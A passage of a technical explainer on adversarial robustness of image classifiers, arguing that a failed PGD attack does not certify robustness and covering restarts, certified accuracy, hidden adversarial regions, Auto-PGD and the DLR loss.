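# Adversarial robustness beyond PGD: why passing one attack does not certify a model

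## What the PGD attack does and what its failure shows

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs within stated limits. An input altered within those limits that makes the model answer wrongly is called an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts that Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the first ones for deep networks. Image classifiers with excellent test scores misread altered pictures that a person could not tell from the originals. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and they usually judge a defence by attacking the defended model and counting the inputs on which the attack fails.

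Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the attack most people use. It changes an input in small steps that raise the model's loss, returning the input after each step to the region the attacker may use. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD central to the field, and it remains so. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. People often call a model robust when PGD finds no adversarial example, but PGD can miss examples that exist, and how much its failure shows depends on how it searches.

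### The classifier and the ball around an input

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values), computes a score $z_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and answers with the class that has the highest score. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x).$$

The model errs when the margin $m$ is negative. Training and attacks usually use a loss instead, a smooth function that is large when the model does badly. The common choice is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes it equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$, so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin. With three or more, a higher loss can occur with a higher margin, so an attack that raises the loss is using a proxy for error. For example, a model that gives the right class 0.40 and two wrong classes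 0.30 each is correct with a loss of 0.92, but if it gives the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, it errs with a loss of only 0.71.

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. The usual threat model lets the attacker pick any point in an epsilon ball, the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Under the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, the attacker may change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ at once. Under the L2 distance, which is ordinary Euclidean distance, $\epsilon$ limits the combined change across the whole image, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse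 Parameter-free Attacks*, also require the altered image to be valid, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The customary L-infinity budgets are 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST budget can be larger because the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, and people can still read the digits easily after changes of 0.25. A budget above 0.5 would be too large, because an attacker could then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

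### The update

PGD holds the model fixed and adjusts a perturbation $\delta$, which it adds to the input. Each step computes

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, so the attacker has to know the network's weights. Under L-infinity, the attack keeps only the sign of each entry, because each pixel has its own allowance and using it in the direction that raises the loss helps even when the slope is shallow. Under L2, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the older fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$.

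PGD takes small steps of size $\alpha$, commonly a quarter of $\epsilon$, and computes a new gradient after each. If a step leaves the $\epsilon$-ball, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves the point back to the nearest point inside. For L-infinity, this means clipping each coordinate of the perturbation to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and for L2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$. The attack often starts at a random point in the ball because the gradient at the original input may point in an unhelpful direction. For the same reason, careful evaluators run it several times from new random points and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

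Mądry and colleagues trained against 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 (with pixels measured from 0 to 255). On MNIST, the 40 steps can cover a distance of 0.4, but the ball of allowed perturbations is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one face cannot reach the opposite one. Recommended practice has since moved to 1,000 steps or more, according to Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

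### A linear model, worked by hand

Take a model with two inputs whose margin, as a function of the perturbation, is

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 2\delta_1 + 3\delta_2,$$

and let the attacker change each input by at most 0.1. The margin falls when $\delta_1$ rises and when $\delta_2$ falls, so the sign step is always $(+\alpha, -\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and a start at the original input, PGD moves to (0.04, −0.04), where the margin is 0.8, and then to (0.08, −0.08), where it is 0.6. The third step would land on (0.12, −0.12), outside the ball, and the projection brings it back to (0.1, −0.1). The margin there is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. Every later step goes out and comes back to the same corner. A random start changes the route but not the end: from (−0.05, 0.02) the attack reaches that corner in four steps.

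The attack has failed, because the margin is still positive. In this case one can also show that nothing better was available. For any linear margin with weights $w$, and any $\delta$ whose coordinates are all at most $\epsilon$ in size,

$$m(\delta) = m(0) + w\cdot\delta \;\geq\; m(0) - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = m(0) - \epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

Each term $w_i\delta_i$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon|w_i|$, and setting $\delta_i = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ reaches that limit for every term at once. The worst margin is therefore the clean margin minus $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights, here 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is what PGD found. (For an L2 ball of the same radius, the L2 norm replaces the L1 norm, and the worst margin is about 0.64.) So for a linear model, if the margin is still positive once PGD has settled in its corner, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction.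 The proof of this is the bound on each term, and PGD only finds the point that attains it.

The same formula explains why small changes do so much damage. With thousands of pixels, the sum $\|w\|_1$ is large, and many tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% after one sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Training on such noise also protects a network much less than training on adversarial examples. A network they trained on images with a random $\pm\epsilon$ added to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM examples.

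### What a deep network takes away

Many deep networks use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$ and are either off (output 0) or on (output $z$). Within a region of inputs where no unit switches, the whole network is linear and the calculation above holds exactly. A ball around a real image usually overlaps many such regions, each with its own linear function, and the gradient at a point describes only the region containing that point.

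One unit is enough to spoil the argument. Let there be a single input with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the margin

$$m(\delta) = 1 - 2\delta - 60\max(0, -\delta - 0.07).$$

At the original input the unit is off and the margin falls as $\delta$ rises. PGD therefore increases $\delta$, stops at 0.1 with a margin of 0.8, and reports failure. But there is an adversarial example at $\delta = -0.1$, where the margin is −0.6. With small steps, PGD reaches it only from a start to the left of −0.07, and a uniformly random start falls there 15% of the time. Twenty random restarts would all miss it about one time in 25. Those odds are reassuring, but we can calculate them only because we know the formula. For a network with thousands of inputs, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to an error, and a string of failures would be expected whether that share were zero or one in a billion.

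More steps do not necessarily help either. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 1,000 steps against twelve models trained to be robust. Successful runs took a median of two or three steps, while failed runs often fell into a cycle, moving between the same few points on the surface of the ball. Each step of PGD with a fixed step size depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same moves indefinitely. On eight of the twelve models, at least half of the failed runs had completed such a cycle within 90 steps, so the remaining 900 or so steps would have tested nothing new.

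The linear attack that kept returning to (0.1, −0.1) was also in a loop, and that loop was at the true worst point. In a deep network, the same behaviour shows only that continuing this run won't help. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but even they allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

### Success, failure and three accuracies

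A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, however crude the search, and anyone can check it by feeding the altered input to the model. A failed attack shows only that this search, with its particular loss, step size, number of steps and starting points, found no adversarial example. Robustness is a claim about every point in the ball, and PGD checks only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. A failed attack is some evidence of robustness if one knows how often the same search succeeds on similar models that have adversarial examples, but the failed run does not supply that rate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, therefore slightly overstates the point in writing that "a single failed attack is not evidence of robustness".

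The asymmetry carries over to whole test sets. Three shares of the test inputs matter:

- Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no adversarial example exists in the ball.
- True robust accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball.
- Attacked accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack.

If a valid proof covers an input, the model is right everywhere in that input's ball, so the first share cannot exceed the second. If the model is right everywhere in the ball, it is right at whatever point the attack returns, so the second cannot exceed the third. Hence

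$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts against all three, since the ball includes the original input. Inputs on which both the proof and the attack fail make up the gap between the two ends, and it is unknown whether the model is robust on them.

Only the outer two numbers are available in practice, and papers often print the right-hand one under the name "robust accuracy". The results that Mądry and colleagues reported for their own two networks show how far it can move while the model stays the same:

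| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon$ = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM (one step) | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Every figure in a column is a correct upper bound on the same network's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. Someone who stopped after one 40-step run on MNIST would have overstated the true robust accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points. The table does not show how much more a better search would have lowered the bound.

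The bound can also be nearly uninformative. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper, by Uri Shaham and two co-authors, that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$ after testing with FGSM alone. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. A classifier gives identical images the same label, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the largest class's share of the test set.

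A lower bound on robust accuracy needs a proof. One method is to compute a set that contains every output the network could produce on the ball, then check that the correct class scores highest throughout that set. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2017) gave an early result, an MNIST network with a provable error below 5.8% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is a certified accuracy above 94.2%. This figure isn't comparable to the 89.3% in the table, because it comes from a different network and a ball with a third of the radius. The inequality holds only when the model, test set and threat model are the same.

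Attacks can also expose errors in robustness proofs. If an attack finds an adversarial example closer to an input than the radius certified for that input, the proof or the code behind it is wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares the two distances, finds that the certified radius is consistently no larger, and takes this as confirmation that its certificates are sound. The check is worth making, but it does not prove soundness, because a false certificate will still pass if the attack is too weak to find the nearby adversarial example.

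### Training against the attack

The same search serves for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it along the way. Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a min-max problem over the model's parameters $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst perturbation for the current model, and in the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) turn this into a loop that draws a batch of inputs, searches for the worst perturbation of each against the current parameters, and then updates the parameters on the perturbed batch as if it were ordinary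 data.

If the true inner maximum were small for some input, no allowed attack could fool the model on it. But PGD returns the loss at only one point in the ball, which is a lower bound on the maximum. A low adversarial loss in training may mean that the adversarial examples are gone, or that the attack used in training no longer finds them. Mądry and colleagues saw FGSM training fail in the second way. At large $\epsilon$, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that this one-step attack produces, and showed no robustness against PGD.

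## The argument that PGD is a sufficient test, and where it stops

Adversarial training and robustness tests both rely on PGD coming close to the worst point in each ball. A deep network's loss, as a function of the perturbation, has many local maxima (points where every small move lowers it), so a search that only climbs seems likely to get stuck at a poor one. Earlier researchers had concluded that finding the worst point was intractable and used a linear approximation instead, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck, and their results remain the main argument for trusting it.

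### A hundred thousand restarts

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether PGD's result depends heavily on where it starts. For each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, it ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random starting points in the L-infinity ball around the image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

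The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, in nearly perpendicular directions. The loss dipped along the line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, and it hardly matters which one the attack reaches.

From this they conjectured that if an attack is first-order, meaning it uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, "it will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If that is right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

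The paper's other attacks were consistent with the conjecture. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, one 40-step PGD run reduced accuracy to 93.2%. Aiming PGD at a particular wrong class for the same number of steps reduced it to 92.7%, and 40 steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss reduced it to 94.0%. Accuracy stayed above 95% on adversarial examples made against other networks. The strongest attack was PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts, which reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

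The fall from 93.2% to 89.3% also shows a limit of the clustering result. With 100 steps per run, going from one run to twenty accounts for 2.5 points of the fall, or about 250 of the 10,000 test images. Runs can end with nearly the same loss and still differ in whether the attack succeeds, because a narrow range of losses can include both right and wrong answers.

Mądry and colleagues compared their first-order attacker with the attacker in modern cryptography, who can do only a polynomial amount of computation (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Cryptographers accept a cipher that no such attacker can break, even if unlimited computation would break it. Mądry and colleagues limited their attacker to using gradients because the computational complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood, and because nearly all optimization in the field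 uses first-order methods.

However, the cryptographic limit restricts the attacker's resources and covers every algorithm that fits within them, whereas a restriction to gradients limits the attacker's method. Someone who has the network's weights can use another method, perhaps without more computation.

Mądry and colleagues also conceded that their experiments could not rule out "some isolated maxima with much larger function value", but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding such points. This argument is relevant to how the network will fare against other gradient attacks. It does not show that the ball contains no adversarial example, because an isolated maximum can be adversarial like any other.

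### Support from later work

Much of the argument has held up. Later L-infinity attacks, including the AutoAttack ensemble that Croce and Hein published in 2020, lowered the two networks' accuracy by only a few more percentage points.

Results are similar for more recent models, at least on large images. Doldo and colleagues compared plain 1,000-step PGD with the scores on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with an ensemble of attacks. PGD came within 1% of the ensemble's figure on four of five ImageNet models. The agreement was looser on small images, within 3% on three CIFAR-10 models and within 7% on four CIFAR-100 models. Doldo and colleagues also restarted PGD from a random point whenever it fell into a loop, using at most 500 steps per image in total. This lowered accuracy under attack by at most 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR models.

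For many current models, a careful PGD run gives nearly the same robust accuracy as an ensemble of attacks that takes much more compute. But both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and the ensemble also relies largely on gradients. If both evaluations miss the same adversarial examples, they will give similar figures that are both too high.

Exact search doesn't have that weakness. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that no smaller change would have worked. By this measure, adversarial training increased the distortion an attacker needs by a factor of 4.2. The training had therefore moved the errors further away, not just hidden them from PGD, at least in the networks the paper could search exactly.

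A theorem also supports the case for PGD. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely, 2020) studies ReLU networks with random weights whose layers get narrower from input to output. For most such networks and most inputs $x$ with $d$ coordinates, an adversarial example lies within an L2 distance of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and gradient descent with small enough steps is guaranteed to find it. This helps explain why gradient attacks work so easily on undefended networks. The theorem can't be used to interpret a failed attack on a defended network, because adversarial training moves the weights away from random values until gradient attacks stop working.

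A loss curve that rises quickly and levels off, as Mądry and colleagues' did, does not measure robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained networks against PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He recorded the loss at each of 20 attack steps for 3,000 correctly classified images per model. The adversarially trained models had similar average curves but substantially different robust accuracies. The experiment used a single small architecture, but it shows that regular loss curves can accompany very different degrees of robustness.

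### The statistics of failed restarts

Suppose a PGD run from a random start fools the model on a given image with probability $p$. If the starts are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ failures we can rule out, at 95% confidence, any $p$ that would have made such a streak less than 5% likely. The largest value we cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

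where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. Twenty failed runs leave room for a success rate of up to 14%, and 100,000 leave room for 0.003%. No number of failures brings the limit to zero.

The probability $p$ is the share of starting points from which PGD reaches an error. It can be much larger than the share of the ball where the model errs. In the one-unit example of the previous section, the errors fill about 5% of the interval, but PGD reaches them from 15% of the starting points. This is why restarting PGD is a much better test than trying random perturbations.

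Even so, $p$ measures the chance that this particular search succeeds. An attacker needs only one adversarial example and can look for it in another way, so a tiny $p$ indicates robustness only against attackers who search as the evaluator did.

The same formula applies to the choice of images. If the five images from each dataset were a random sample and all five showed clustered losses, up to 45% of the dataset's images could still behave differently, at 95% confidence. Running 100,000 restarts per image does not reduce that figure.

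### A network with a hidden corner

It is easy to write down a network on which Mądry and colleagues' experiment would give perfect results and the wrong conclusion. Take two classes and ten inputs, and write $u_i = \delta_i/\epsilon$, so that the L-infinity ball becomes the cube $[-1,1]^{10}$. Let $s = (1,-1,1,-1,\dots)$ be a list of alternating signs, and let the margin be

$$m(u) = 1 - 0.05\sum_i u_i - 4\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i s_i u_i - 9\Big).$$

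Three ReLU units are enough to compute this, two for the plain sum and one for the last term. At the original input, $u = 0$, the last unit is off and the margin is 1.

While that unit is off, the margin falls slowly as any coordinate increases. Each sign step therefore raises all ten coordinates by the same amount, and PGD ends at the corner where every $u_i = 1$. The alternating sum is zero there, so the last unit is still off. The margin is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the attack fails. But at the corner $u = s$, the plain sum is 0 and the alternating sum is 10, so the last unit outputs 1 and the margin is 1 − 4 = −3.

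The unit is on only where $\sum_i s_i u_i > 9$. To see how small this region is, let $w_i = 1 - s_i u_i$ be the distance of each coordinate from its value at the hidden corner. The condition becomes $\sum_i w_i < 1$ with every $w_i \geq 0$, which describes a simplex (the ten-dimensional counterpart of a triangle) of volume $1/10!$. The whole cube has volume $2^{10}$, so the region's share is

$$\frac{1}{10!\cdot 2^{10}} \approx 2.7\times 10^{-10}.$$

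A run that starts in this region climbs to the hidden corner, because the last unit's slope outweighs the gentle one. A run that starts anywhere else never enters the region. Outside it, each step raises all the coordinates equally, and since five count positively in the alternating sum and five negatively, the sum doesn't change. Clipping at 1 can't bring the run into the region either. Clipping a coordinate that counts positively only makes the sum smaller, and a coordinate that counts negatively must be below 0 inside the region, so a point where one has reached 1 is outside it. This argument works for any step size.

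If we ran PGD on this network from 100,000 random starts, the chance of finding the error would be about 1 in 37,000. Almost certainly, every run would end at exactly the same loss, about 0.47, a tighter cluster than any real network is likely to show. We would need about 2.6 billion starts for an even chance of finding the error. If we extend the construction to the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and scale down the gentle slope to match, the region's share falls below $10^{-2000}$, so no feasible number of restarts would find the error.

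However, the error can be found without the gradient. An attacker who reads the weights can see that the last unit turns on near $u = s$ and try that point, and a bound on the unit's output would reveal the danger just as quickly. The threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the network, but PGD uses only the gradient at the points it visits.

This network's weights were chosen by hand to defeat the test. It shows that clustered losses do not imply robustness, but it does not show how often training produces a region like this.

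### Errors that restarts miss in trained networks

One answer comes from a network that Mądry's own group trained. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) attacked the "secret" model, an adversarially trained MNIST network from the group's public attack challenge. The group had trained it for the L-infinity ball with $\epsilon$ = 0.3, but Croce and colleagues measured perturbations by L2 distance.

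Inside a region where no ReLU unit switches, finding the misclassified point closest to the original image is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. There are too many regions to check them all, so the attack starts from a known error and tries to bring it closer to the original, whereas PGD starts near the original and looks for an error. The attack takes a training image that the network assigns to another class, moves it in a straight line towards the original until just before the network's answer changes, and samples random points nearby. It solves the convex problem in each sampled point's region and keeps the result if it is closer to the original than the best error so far. It makes up to 500 such attempts from each of five starting images.

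On the first 500 test images, the two searches left these accuracies:

| L2 budget $\epsilon$ | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Search over linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

At $\epsilon$ = 2.0, at least 252 of the 500 images had an adversarial example that 10,000 runs of PGD failed to find. For each of these images, the failures imply a success rate below about 0.03% per run. That may well be accurate, but the adversarial example still exists. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network under L2 with PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at $\epsilon$ = 4.5, which gave a badly wrong impression of the challenge network's robustness.

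Strictly speaking, the conjecture about first-order attacks survives this result, because the search over linear regions doesn't climb the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which does follow gradients, left 64.4% at $\epsilon$ = 2.0 after 100,000 iterations, a worse result than the restarted PGD's. But a network that resists every gradient attack is not necessarily robust. The clustering that Mądry and colleagues observed in L-infinity balls also fails to carry over, since 10,000 starts do so much better than one. Croce and colleagues found the largest errors in networks trained for L-infinity and tested under L2.

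Ordinary training can leave such errors too, though far fewer. On an MNIST network with no adversarial training, 10,000 PGD starts at $\epsilon$ = 2.0 left 14 of the 500 images correctly classified, and the search over regions left one. But on a network trained against L2 attacks, restarted PGD found more adversarial examples than the region search did at several budgets, including 2.0 and 2.5. PGD also fails when the gradient points in an unhelpful direction, so the results don't show that the missed errors occupy tiny regions like the hidden corner.

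*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence for L-infinity balls. Its attack searches over the on/off states of the units instead of over inputs. With all the states fixed, the network is linear and a standard solver can find the lowest margin exactly. A network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ combinations of states, so the attack first fixes a few units and computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole group of combinations that share those states. If the bound is positive, the group contains no errors and the attack discards it. The attack then concentrates on the groups with the most negative bounds.

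Zhang and colleagues tested the attack from *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* on hard cases, which Zhang's slides for the paper define as inputs that no verifier could prove robust and that withstood both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts. The attack found adversarial examples among them. Nobody had planted these errors, so small trained networks sometimes have adversarial examples that many long PGD runs miss. It is harder to say how common they are, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked inputs on which the other methods had failed.

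Researchers can also train such errors into a network deliberately. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with known but well-hidden errors to check whether verifiers ever certify something false. They generated random inputs with random labels, and for half of them chose a point near the edge of the ball where the network should err. One part of the loss trained the network to give the wrong answer at these points, aiming for it to score only 0.01 higher than the correct one so that the error would not attract the attack. The other part was adversarial training with PGD, using up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, which removed the errors PGD could find. To keep the network from forgetting earlier perturbations, they trained it on those from the last 300 passes through the data as well as the newest.

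Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with 5,000-step PGD from 1,000 starts. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted errors, which were spread over 26 networks. Some of these networks have only ten inputs, the same number as the hidden-corner network. In the two networks where they measured the distance from a planted error to a correct answer, it was less than 0.001 per input on average, while the balls had radii of 0.5 and 0.2.

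The attacks also found no adversarial examples around the 260 inputs with no planted error. On the networks with one convolutional layer and ReLU units, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 45% of these inputs robust. PGD therefore gave the same result for inputs with a known adversarial example and for inputs with a proof that none exists. The benchmark has since become part of an annual contest for verifiers, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes some of its errors as designed to be difficult for PGD to find.

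These networks are less artificial than the hidden corner, because gradient descent found the weights. But Zhou and colleagues had to train for the errors explicitly, and reported that the two aims conflicted and made training difficult. Ordinary adversarial training includes only the second aim, so it doesn't reward hidden errors, but it also can't remove those that PGD doesn't reach.

No one knows how often such errors occur in large networks. Finding out would take a method that settles every case, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers can still fully verify only networks much smaller and simpler than most in use. The main exceptions are systems that engineers deliberately keep small, such as safety-critical aircraft controllers.

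## Why PGD misses adversarial inputs that other standard attacks find

PGD also misses adversarial examples that other standard attacks find easily. Its steps may be too large to reach them, its loss may be flat, it may target the wrong class, or the gradient may be useless. Each problem has a standard remedy, and Croce and Hein combined several of them in AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack has since become the usual minimum test for a new defence.

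### Steps of a fixed size

A sign step moves every coordinate by the full step size $\alpha$, however close that coordinate already is to its best value. Take a single input with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the margin

$$m(\delta) = 20\,|\delta - 0.03| - 0.1.$$

The model errs only when $\delta$ is between 0.025 and 0.035. From $\delta = 0$, PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ steps over this interval to 0.04, then back to 0, and keeps repeating these two moves. The margin is 0.5 at 0 and 0.1 at 0.04. PGD with a random start succeeds a quarter of the time. If we instead halve the step twice, to 0.01, and continue from 0.04, where the margin is lower, the next step lands on 0.03, where the margin is −0.1.

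The cycles that Doldo and colleagues found in failed runs can arise in the same way. In their two-dimensional illustration, the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the ball, and the steps jump back and forth on either side of it. PGD misses nothing by cycling here, because the ball contains no adversarial example, but in the one-input case the same behaviour makes it miss one that is inside the ball.

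Auto-PGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, adjusts its step size as it runs. It begins with a step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the ball, so that it can explore widely. At set checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step in either of these cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
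- It kept the same step size at the last checkpoint, and its best loss has not improved since.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best point found so far and searches more finely around it. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which steadies the large early steps. The user chooses only the total number of steps, and a larger number gives a longer exploration.

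Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. But the gain was small, as Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that was most often the strongest. Doldo and colleagues found that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size, and sometimes does worse.

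Most of the models on which ordinary PGD did best had misleading gradients, and the best step size for them was the largest, $2\epsilon$. At that size, PGD jumps from one side of the ball of allowed perturbations to the other, and Croce and Hein compare it to an "informed random search".

### A loss with no slope

The cross-entropy loss can be written in terms of the scores as $L = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating it, and using the fact that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

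$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y).$$

For each wrong class $i$, there is a direction that raises its score fastest relative to the correct class's score. The loss gradient is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the probability the model gives that class. When the model is very confident in the correct class, all the weights are close to zero.

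In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not matter to an L-infinity attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$. A class whose score is $m$ below the correct class's score has a probability of about $e^{-m}$, which rounds to zero once $m$ exceeds roughly 104. If every wrong class is that far behind, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move from its starting point.

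The problem starts at a much smaller margin, about 17. The usual code computes the weight of the correct class as $p_y - 1$, which rounds to zero there because 32-bit numbers near 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart. At larger margins, the computed gradient no longer includes the part that lowers the correct class's score.

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but makes every margin 1,000 times larger, which can shrink the cross-entropy gradient to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant can therefore make a failed PGD attack work. Croce and Hein tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, whose cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel. PGD was ineffective against the original network but estimated its robustness much more accurately after the division.

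Another remedy is to lower the margin directly, as Carlini and Wagner's loss does. Its gradient doesn't fade as the model becomes more confident. It does grow and shrink with the scores, however, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein's own loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the scale altogether. If $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, then

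$$\mathrm{DLR}(x) = -\frac{m(x)}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, the DLR loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 or adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss. It stays between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest score because, with the second-highest, the loss would equal −1 at every correctly classified point and its gradient would be zero. DLR therefore needs at least three classes.

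Changing the loss strengthened the attack much more than changing the step size. On the same 43 models, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with Carlini and Wagner's loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

The most extreme case was a network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a different loss in place of cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 89.48% when Auto-PGD maximized the cross-entropy loss and 0.49% when it maximized the DLR loss. Someone who ran only the first attack would have concluded that this was the most robust CIFAR-10 network ever built, when it was one of the least robust in the study.

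### Classes that the search never tries

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so it pushes the input towards whichever wrong class is currently closest. The ball of allowed inputs may contain none that the model assigns to that class, but some that it assigns to another wrong class. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear model that has one input and three classes.

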